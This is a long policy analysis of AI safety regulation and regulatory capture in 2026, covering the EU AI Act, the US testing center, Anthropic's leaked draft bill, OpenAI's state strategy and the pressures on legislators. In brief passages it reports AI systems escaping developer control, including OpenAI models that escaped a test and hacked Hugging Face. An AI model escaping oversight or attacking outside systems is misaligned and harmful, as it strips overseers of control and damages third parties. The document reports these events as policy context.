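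The industry publicly asked for a delay before it happened, and companies got sixteen of the twenty-four months they wanted for high-risk uses. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on Europe's weak economy had shaped the Commission's agenda, also called for a pause in September 2025. Late standards, worries about growth and lobbying all added to the pressure for a delay, and the public evidence can't separate their effects.

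### What survived in Europe

Companies got no pause for general-purpose models. ComplexDiscovery noted in June that the AI Office would take on its full enforcement role on August 2, 2026, as planned. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger role for the office among the omnibus's main changes. Since August 2, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, order them to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

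The surviving duties are the ones closest to what AI safety advocates want, and they probably lasted for two reasons. First, they apply to few developers, whereas rules on hiring or lending affect ordinary businesses in every legislator's district, as Colorado's 127 lobbying groups showed. Second, they had been in force for almost a year when the omnibus passed, and most of the leading developers had signed the finished code. Those companies had already done much of the work of complying, so a pause would mainly have helped competitors that had not.

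## Appointed officials and regulatory capture

Legislatures pass AI safety laws, but appointed officials test the models, draft the detailed rules and decide which violations to pursue. A company that loses a vote in a legislature can still lobby these officials, or whoever appointed them. The main American example is a small testing office in the Commerce Department. It has had three names since 2023 and had no permanent director in early November 2026.

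### An appointee's position

A legislator who angers a powerful industry stays in office until the next election and can use that time to rally voters, as Bores did. An appointed official has no voters to rally, and complaining in public may only get them fired sooner, since whoever appointed them can often dismiss them at will.

Other people also set appointed officials' budgets. The Commerce Department's testing office gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Leading the Future pledged to spend about that much against Bores alone.

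The office also depends on the companies it tests. To test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the office needs a version that doesn't refuse to answer, and for most leading models only the developer can supply one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the office, says developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards (NIST, 2026). They do this voluntarily, so a developer that disliked one evaluation could decline the next. This gives officials a reason to stay on good terms with developers, even if none has ever refused.

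Hiring also creates a risk of regulatory capture, because many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them and may want to work there again.

### What counts as capture

The idea of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve an industry instead of the public, dates to at least the 1950s. Its best-known version comes from a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and benefit most from it. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article.

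Stigler's argument depends on how easily each side can organize, as ProMarket (2021) explains. Suppose a rule costs ten million customers $1 each and earns five companies $2 million each. Hardly any customer will go to a hearing over a dollar, but each company can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on lobbyists and still profit. A later ProMarket article objects that Stigler overclaimed by writing "as a rule," since an industry's advantage in organizing does not mean it always wins.

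Stigler was mostly thinking of rules that an industry wants, such as licenses that keep out competitors. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects something similar with AI, where large technology companies could shape early laws that then protect them from smaller rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) partly disagrees, because technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. Its greater concern is that schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies, all of which could lose business to AI, might press a central regulator to restrict the technology for their own benefit.

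AI safety advocates mostly worry that officials will weaken rules or stop enforcing them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this "corrosive capture" and mention federal preemption as one way it can happen. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. The FTC's proposed policy statement on state AI laws would work in much the same way.

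Carpenter and Moss also think people diagnose capture far too easily. Scholars have often quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision of the railroads while hardly supervising them, and he expected it to adopt the railroads' point of view over time. But Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which is one interested lawyer's prediction, is not evidence of what the commission went on to do.

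In their definition, capture consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest, and the industry causes this by its own intent and action. Someone who alleges capture should therefore provide three things:

- an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
- evidence that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted
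- evidence that the industry deliberately pursued this change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

A motive is not enough, and neither is the fact that companies benefited.

Capture also comes in degrees. The public is still better off with a weakly captured regulation than without it, but if capture is strong, the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it entirely. A testing office that toned down its reports but still caught some dangerous models would be weakly captured, and closing it would make the public less safe.

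Dilution is a narrower idea than capture. A single policy is diluted if it ends up weaker than its sponsor intended, whatever the cause. Hochul's amendments diluted the RAISE Act whether or not lobbyists were behind them, but one weakened law doesn't show that New York's officials consistently serve the industry. Capture can also occur without dilution, if a policy served the industry from the start.

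Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is less likely to count as capture when it comes through elections and legislation than when a regulator starts it, because voters have had a chance to approve it. This is a fair defense of a new president who openly changes an agency's mission. It is less convincing when voters barely considered the subject, and AI testing probably decided few votes in the 2024 presidential election.

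### How experts saw industry influence in 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics or researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups or foundations, and four with people at similar organizations in Europe. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

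The experts saw a list of ways an industry can influence policy and said which they thought mattered most for AI at the time. The table lists the six most common answers.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider, for example by warning that regulation would help China win an AI race |
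| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives talk to officials in private meetings, at dinners and at briefings |
| Academia | 10 | Companies fund research and provide the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their models and publicize favorable examples |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives' technical reputation or want to associate with them |
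| Media | 7 | Companies influence news coverage, which in turn influences officials |

One expert thought that companies' voluntary safety policies essentially set the agenda for regulation. The disclosure laws that California and New York later passed are consistent with this view, though legislators may also have chosen disclosure because nobody yet knew which precautions worked best.

A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details because they know far more about them than officials do. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. An agency with few technical experts would be at the same disadvantage.

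Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought this made little sense when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Most did not think American AI policy was already captured. The experts also named fourteen goals for AI regulation, so people who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether a policy serves the public.

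The study shows what a small group of experts believed, and the list they saw may have prompted some of their answers. It also took place before most of the relevant events, around the time Wiener introduced SB 1047. Wei and colleagues left private threats out of their discussion because they considered them less relevant to the United States, a choice that looks dated after the super PAC campaign against Bores. One expert had already noticed an early sign of such pressure in Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 announcement that it would give money to candidates who shared its views and oppose those who did not. The expert said many elected officials understood this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

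*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 249 instances of what it calls capture mechanisms and urges policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. The most common justification it found was that regulation stifles innovation, which fits what Wei's experts said about agenda-setting. Examples of companies trying to influence policy don't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, though, which also requires showing which policies changed as a result and that the changes harmed the public.

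### The American testing center

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and develop standards. The institute had no power to block a model's release. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure soon after Trump took office in January 2025. In February, Fortune (2025) reported fears that layoffs would cripple the institute.

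In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

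Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that the center kept testing models after its name changed, although many people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. According to CyberScoop, it worked informally with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether their models could help with hacking or with building biological or nuclear weapons.

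In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center. According to a Washington Post account reposted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), he started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Mitchell's sources said he was still onboarding when the department picked someone else. Either way, his superiors did not have to hold a hearing or defend their decision to anyone.

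The Post's sources said officials objected to Burns because he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration over military uses of its models. A department official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. No report suggests that an AI company asked for his removal. Burns's case shows how easily a president's staff can remove an appointee for political reasons, but it is not evidence that the industry controlled the center. An official who wanted to prevent capture could have had good reason to question his appointment, since he would have been testing his former employer's models. But the reported objection was about the administration's dispute with Anthropic, not a conflict of interest.

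His replacement, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then worked at MITRE, a technology research nonprofit, according to MeriTalk. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, though the department had announced him in April as the center's next director without mentioning a time limit. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

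Industry money might also influence officials through the staff they hire. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes a White House technology adviser under Biden who hired staff through a little-known law. The adviser and the staff had ties to a nonprofit whose funders included a major investor in Anthropic, and the staff later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. An industry could plausibly gain influence this way, but the staff may already have held those views. Any influence in this case would have favored stricter AI rules.

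### The halt to published evaluations

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models before release and how much the public should see.

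The order, signed on June 2, gave much of the work on cyber risks to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency were to develop a classified process for measuring what advanced models could do in a cyberattack. Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials supporting a role for the NSA but asking them to let the center keep publishing where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help researchers outside government and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

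The center kept publishing some work. NIST lists evaluations of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models that came out after the reported halt, and a guide to handling incidents during AI training. Evaluations of Chinese models don't embarrass American developers, so the industry has the least reason to dislike them. They also fit the administration's aim of competing with China, and evaluations of American models may raise harder questions about secrecy.

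By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House could change or suppress findings to please technology companies, while others thought closer ties to the president might bring the center more money and attention.

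These changes do not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The public probably benefits when an independent office publishes what it finds about dangerous models, but officials could reasonably object that some findings would help attackers. A developer might prefer to keep a bad result private, but there is no public evidence that one asked for the halt. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

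That support could still be self-interested. In 2025, OpenAI wanted a safety agreement with a federal agency to count as compliance with state law. A federal center that tests models but cannot block them would be very useful to a company with that goal.

### Britain's institute and its missing bill

Britain also opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to crime and national security, leaving out bias and free speech. But the institute kept testing frontier models and later ran a joint exercise with the American center. Its budget is about eight times the American center's, according to ABC News.

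The bigger loss for AI safety advocates was a law the Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto, which would have set binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models." After Labour won, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation," and a year later it had not introduced a bill. British newspapers reported that ministers were waiting partly to stay close to the Trump administration, which disliked such rules.

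The delay left the institute dependent on voluntary access to models, which suits companies that want to set their own terms. But this benefit is weak evidence that companies caused the delay, and no one appears to have traced either the new name or the missing bill to a company's request. Ministers also wanted investment and good relations with Washington. Because the government had made a promise in its manifesto, its failure to keep it is easy to see.

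### When the White House turned toward model review

The Trump administration had favored light regulation of AI, but in 2026 it began to review powerful models more closely, partly because Anthropic's Mythos model had shown an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported in April that Susie Wiles planned to meet Dario Amodei about the model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worried about what it could do to banks, and Wiles took his concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. The testing center announced wider agreements with developers in May, and Trump signed the order on cyber risks in June.

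Also in June, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic that led it to take its best models, Mythos and Fable, offline, even though the administration had promised to free innovators from government standards. Sy and Hudgins called the action unprecedented. Axios called the controls effectively a licensing system that could later affect other developers. A White House official told Axios that innovation was still the top priority, "but our hands were tied" (*They screwed us*, 2026). Syzov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that the department lifted the controls by the end of the month, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's security plans.

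This is good evidence that a frightening new capability can matter more to officials than the industry's general wish to be left alone. However, the controls applied to a company already in a dispute with the administration, and Axios' sources partly blamed personality clashes. Amazon had also raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Bessent, so another company's warning played a part.

It may also have helped that David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two Silicon Valley figures who had shaped the administration's light approach, were giving up their White House roles. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) described the administration as susceptible to outside interests and as having contradictory impulses on AI regulation.

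The turn also had limits. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked the leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact with "tremendous self-policing." The White House did not explain how it would check compliance. When a reporter at a lunch with technology leaders asked about guardrails, Trump again favored self-regulation, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

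State AI safety advocates gained little from this. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic aide who had worked with Sacks and Krishnan on preempting state AI laws, stayed on to continue their work. The White House could now review a dangerous model itself while still trying to stop states from writing their own rules.

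## When the company pressing for rules is an AI company

Anthropic is part of the AI industry but has sided with AI safety advocates in supporting regulation. As a frontier developer, it is subject to safety laws, yet it endorsed SB 53, is Public First's largest known backer and has asked Congress to regulate companies like itself. Some critics call this regulatory capture and say the rules would hurt smaller companies. Others worry that any rules Anthropic helps write will be too weak.

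### What Anthropic has asked for

In 2024 Anthropic asked for large cuts to SB 1047 and gave the amended bill only lukewarm support. A year later it lobbied on SB 53 and endorsed it shortly before the final vote. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) said it preferred federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations," but that AI was advancing too fast to wait for Washington to agree.

By then, late amendments had cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The amendments also let developers send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for models they used only internally, instead of publishing the assessments. Anthropic had wanted SB 1047 to exclude contractors, but no public record shows that it requested any of the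 cuts to SB 53. It still supported the bill after the cuts.

In 2026 the company turned to Congress. In June it published proposals called the Advanced AI Framework. That same month its chief executive, Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He has also compared frontier models to airplanes and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards.

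Amodei made a longer list of requests on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly and noted that the company had already adopted some of these measures voluntarily.

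### The leaked draft

In October, between the two essays, a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices leaked to the press. The bill would have required much less than Amodei had asked for.

Anthropic's draft bill would have required independent evaluators to examine frontier developers and their models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says developers could have paid their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. The Commerce Department could have blocked a model only by convincing a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.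 Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) says no other agency or official could have suspended a model.

The word "imminent" could have made the blocking power hard to use. If an evaluator found that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but nobody was known to have tried, the department might struggle to prove that an attack was imminent. By contrast, aviation regulators can ground an airplane that fails a safety standard without proving that it is about to crash.

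Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could have certified themselves, and the Commerce Department could never have set standards for them. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would have preempted the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A federal court deciding whether to block a model would have had to weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. However, Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on models that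 escape containment.

Anthropic soon promised to revise the wording on preemption. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying. Cimino said the revision would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended a role for the courts because officials could abuse the power to halt models, but agreed that the burden of proof must not be so high that they never use it. Mowshowitz replied that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterward.

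In December Amodei said he had not read the draft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he blamed his staff for going beyond their task and writing the preemption language too broadly. He said some congressional offices had requested the text and that the company's position had not changed.

Commercial self-interest could explain the limits on blocking models, but Anthropic also had unusual reasons to fear the government. The Trump administration had labeled it a "supply chain risk," and the company was suing over the label, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law*. In June, Commerce Department export controls had led the company to take its best models offline. A company with that history could sincerely want strict safety rules and still want a judge to check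 the department's decisions. Either motive would have produced a bill that made dangerous models harder to stop.

### The charge of capture

The best-known accusation came in October 2025 from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) quotes his claim that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

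Part of this argument is that writing safety plans, filing reports and hiring auditors costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. If the work cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue from a company earning $500 million and 0.05% from one earning $10 billion. A large developer might accept that expense if it discouraged new competitors. Critics of the Illinois law, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, made a similar complaint, saying it "picks winners" (Reed, 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*).

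The other part is about fear. Customers and officials who expect AI to cause a catastrophe may prefer a company that, like Anthropic, has built its reputation on caution. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading.

The R Street Institute applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI safety. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal liquor. The institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, which leaves companies that profit from regulation as the bootleggers. The advocates can be sincere under this theory. The theory doesn't show that a rule is bad, because a rule can enrich a company and still protect the public.

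Anthropic's main reply is that its proposals apply only to companies earning more than $500 million a year, as PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* reports. This is a good answer for the California and New York laws, whose main duties start at that threshold. The competitors those laws cover, such as Google and Meta, can easily afford to comply, but a company approaching the threshold has more reason to worry.

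SB 53's duties also bind Anthropic, which in December 2025 became the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The leading developers already published safety policies, so the law required only a modest sacrifice from Anthropic and probably gave it little advantage over its main competitors.

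Sacks's claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for the state laws doesn't fit the history. Wiener introduced SB 1047 without the company's support, and Anthropic then lobbied to weaken it. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. The company and the movement have since become harder to separate because, according to PYMNTS, some groups that lobby for stricter state laws now receive funding connected to Anthropic.

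Sacks had a better argument against the leaked federal draft. The draft set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, and he warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* had made the same point about fixed thresholds. A model at the frontier today will be ordinary in a few years, and smaller companies will be able to build one like it. The paper recommends regulating companies instead of individual models. Applying the main duties only to companies above a certain revenue, as California does, would achieve much of this.

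People who want more regulation also accuse AI companies of regulatory capture. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejects Trump's view that no regulation is necessary but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The academic paper *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) similarly argues that companies can use safety practices, such as evaluations and methods for training models to behave well, to steer regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. One example would be evaluators who certify themselves and are paid by the developer.

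Carpenter and Moss would require evidence that the industry had moved policy away from the public interest. SB 53 is hard to call capture by that test, since California had no such law before and the public probably gained something from it. The leaked draft would have come closer, because it would have replaced state laws with a federal system that only Congress could strengthen. But Congress never enacted it, and Anthropic made concessions within days of the leak.

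### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI came to support state safety laws later than Anthropic. In August 2025, it told Newsom in a letter that inconsistent state rules would help Chinese companies. In a comparison with the Space Race, quoted by PYMNTS, OpenAI asked him to imagine California holding back its aerospace industry with regulations.

Less than a year later, OpenAI was asking states to act. Its top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls the plan "reverse federalism." Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) explains that large states would adopt similar rules, which would then work as a national standard without Congress acting. According to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, OpenAI wanted safety laws that the industry could accept. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) presented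 the California, New York and Illinois laws as steps toward a common baseline.

A shared standard spares companies from running several compliance systems, and it can bring safety rules to states that would not have written their own. But it makes those rules harder to strengthen, because a state that wants to go further has to break with the others. Because Hochul insisted on California's wording, the RAISE Act lost most of its early warnings. Axios credits OpenAI with influencing both states' laws, though public documents do not connect the company to particular clauses in New York's.

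The standard can also rise, as it did in Illinois. The state's law added mandatory outside audits, and OpenAI endorsed it. Calvin, who had received a subpoena from OpenAI the year before, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised.

OpenAI went further after its own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026). On September 9, it endorsed four more California bills, including one that required independent risk assessments and another that set standards for AI auditors (Forkast, 2026). Anthropic's draft, which leaked five weeks later, would have preempted state laws on outside evaluation. OpenAI was briefly asking for more on this issue than Anthropic, which had the stronger reputation for safety.

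OpenAI's president, meanwhile, was helping to fund Leading the Future, which wants Congress to override state laws. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) sees the main dispute as over who writes the rules. The two efforts can be compatible, because a company that wants uniform rules can get them from matching state laws or from a single federal law, and state laws it has already accepted could become the model for the federal one.

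### Dilution by a friendly company

Opponents usually weaken a policy by forcing its sponsor to make concessions. A friendly AI company could also weaken it if an advocate who relies on the company's money, expertise or endorsement proposes only rules the company accepts.

Suppose a legislator wants audits and a power to halt dangerous training. A company supports the audits but opposes the power to halt training, and it funds a network that defends friendly legislators at elections. The legislator introduces a bill with only the audits. Nobody has made a threat, and there is no stronger draft to compare the bill with. The public sees only a safety bill that a company and its usual critics both support, although it does less than the legislator wanted.

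Evidence that an AI company had weakened an advocate's policies would have to show that the advocate once wanted more. For example, the advocate might drop a demand soon after the company's support arrived, or attack a weak clause when OpenAI proposed it but not when Anthropic did. Silence on measures the company opposes would be weak evidence, because the advocate may think those measures are unwise or have no chance of passing.

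The leaked draft was a test of this kind, and the advocates criticized it. Hashim lists Bores among the critics, although Public First had spent heavily on his campaign for Congress. Bores had lost that race by then, so he had less to fear from offending the company. The draft was also easy to criticize because a stronger bill was already before Congress.

A harder test is whether candidates support measures that go further than Anthropic wants. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. If candidates whom Public First supported were less willing to back a pause than similar candidates it did not support, that would be some evidence that its support weakens their positions. No one appears to have made this comparison. Even a clear difference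 could arise without any such influence, because the network chooses candidates who already share its views.

The fifteen-day deadline for reporting incidents in SB 53, which Anthropic had requested for SB 1047, is the closest match between an advocate's bill and a friendly company's wishes. But Wiener adopted the deadline before Public First existed, so the network's money is unlikely to explain his decision.

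Anthropic's support for advocates can also attract opposition to them. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's work on AI legislation. If he is right, Anthropic paid to defend Bores against an attack that its own lobbying had helped provoke.

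## Whether elected advocates can keep their commitments

Elected AI safety advocates face pressure from opponents, the federal government and sometimes the companies that support them. Whether they can keep their commitments depends partly on what they committed to. A politician can commit to a position by stating it in public, to a bill by introducing it, and to a vote by announcing it beforehand. Promising not to trade away a particular clause, even if keeping it means the bill fails, is a stronger commitment.

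An elected advocate can keep a commitment without getting the policy enacted. Wiener introduced SB 1047 and got it through the legislature, so he had kept his commitment even though Newsom vetoed the bill. Getting a bill enacted can also mean breaking a commitment. Gounardes and Bores got the RAISE Act signed by giving up its ban on releasing unsafe models, which would have broken a promise to enact that ban but not a vaguer promise to pass an AI safety law. Vague promises are easier to keep, but they give voters less to check.

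### The case for pessimism

The argument that elected advocates will usually fail rests on four premises:

1. AI companies have a great deal at stake in a few laws, and more resources than the people who want those laws.
2. Officeholders need things that companies and their allies can give or withhold, such as campaign money, jobs and federal funds.
3. Opponents have to win at only one decision point, while a sponsor has to get past all of them.
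4. Voters don't notice changes to technical text.

If all of these are true, advocates will lose most of the important clauses and voters won't punish anyone for it. This could happen even if every advocate is sincere.

### Money and staff

As Stigler argued, a few companies with a lot at stake can organize more easily than a large public. AI companies also employ far more lobbyists than advocacy groups do. But Baumgartner and colleagues found little relationship between a side's resources and whether it won.

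The advocates also have much more money than they did in 2024. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported at the end of June that $20 million of the $80 million came from Anthropic. The group's organizers credited the rest largely to a backlash against super PAC attacks on candidates who favor regulation. PYMNTS, summarizing a Politico report from September, wrote that groups in favor of tougher rules can now afford a permanent presence in state capitols.

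This money is less secure than the industry's because much of it comes from one company that could stop giving. It may also help more with some clauses than others. The large developers are divided on outside audits, and some lobby alongside the advocates. But few companies are likely to campaign for a government power to halt their own training runs, so the advocates' disadvantage in resources is probably greatest for the strictest rules.

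### What officeholders need

Companies can sometimes influence a governor without threatening to leave, because the governor may already worry that they will. Connecticut's Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, has discouraged legislators from passing AI rules that he thinks could scare business away, according to Hartford Business Journal's *What are the new AI laws in Connecticut?* This fear is hard for advocates to counter because nobody can promise a governor replacement jobs, whereas a rival super PAC can promise to defend a legislator against attack advertisements.

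Officeholders also need votes, and in 2026 voters increasingly favored regulation. Jeremy Kudon runs the American Innovators Network, which campaigned against the RAISE Act. He told Politico that lawmakers became more attracted to the issue as polls turned against AI, a trend he had no reason to exaggerate because it hurts his own side.

Fiefia's Republican primary in Utah is the best test of whether an advocate can win an election. His opponent, State Senator Dan McCay, had the support of Leading the Future, according to PYMNTS. McCay was also glad that Fiefia's AI bill had died, and said in an interview quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* that he was "very skeptical of anyone trying to scare society into regulations." Republican voters chose the bill's sponsor over one of its critics.

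Fiefia's win doesn't show that his AI bill gained him votes, because voters may have had other reasons to choose him. McCay told the Salt Lake Tribune (2026) that voters were upset about gas, food and housing prices, and dozens of incumbents in Republican states had lost primaries in the preceding weeks. The president of the Utah Senate lost on the same night, and KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026) attributes his loss partly to anger over data centers.

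The federal threats also lost some force. By September the Justice Department had not brought the lawsuits that Trump's executive order threatened, and state lawmakers had come to see the order as ineffective, according to PYMNTS. The department did join xAI's suit against Colorado. But a state legislator in 2027 will know that many states passed AI laws in 2026 and that almost none had to defend them against the federal government.

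Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, found lawmakers of both parties regulating it anyway. Tech Policy Press (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by about the middle of the year, and suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing such laws without greatly reducing the number of laws. If so, the threats deterred hesitant legislatures but had little effect on determined ones. Virginia's may be one of the hesitant ones. VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) reported in February that lawmakers there had scrapped or postponed most of the year's AI bills, although legislatures postpone bills for many reasons.

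### Winning at one decision point

A bill can be likely to pass each step and still be likely to fail overall. For example, if a bill must get past a policy committee, a fiscal committee, a floor vote, the other chamber and the governor, and has an independent 80% chance at each, its chance of becoming law is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The 80% figure is invented for illustration.

Similar arithmetic applies to dilution. If the bill always passes but loses a tenth of its remaining strength at each of the five points, it ends with 59% of its original strength.

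Real decision points are not independent, because public opinion and company support affect all of them. Suppose half of all bills are popular and have a 95% chance at each point, while the other half are unpopular and have a 65% chance. The average chance at each point is still 80%, but about 44% of the bills become law, including 77% of the popular ones and 12% of the unpopular ones. Opponents also choose which decision points to target. If they focus on the governor and cut the chance there from 80% to 30%, the first bill's overall chance falls from 33% to 12%.

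In a similar case in Maryland in 2026, a bill to regulate companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners, passed the state House by 123 votes to 4 (Maryland General Assembly, *HB 952 Third Reading*, 2026). Its last recorded step was a Senate hearing on March 26 (Maryland General Assembly, 2026). Chamber of Progress, the technology trade group, had written to the Senate Finance Committee urging it to oppose the bill (Maryland General Assembly, 2026).

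The Senate committee may have stopped the bill, which had won 123 votes, because both the trade group and EPIC, a group that wants chatbots regulated, found fault with it. In its testimony, *(Maryland) H.B. 952*, EPIC told the committee that the bill as drafted would be ineffective and would expose the state to lawsuits.

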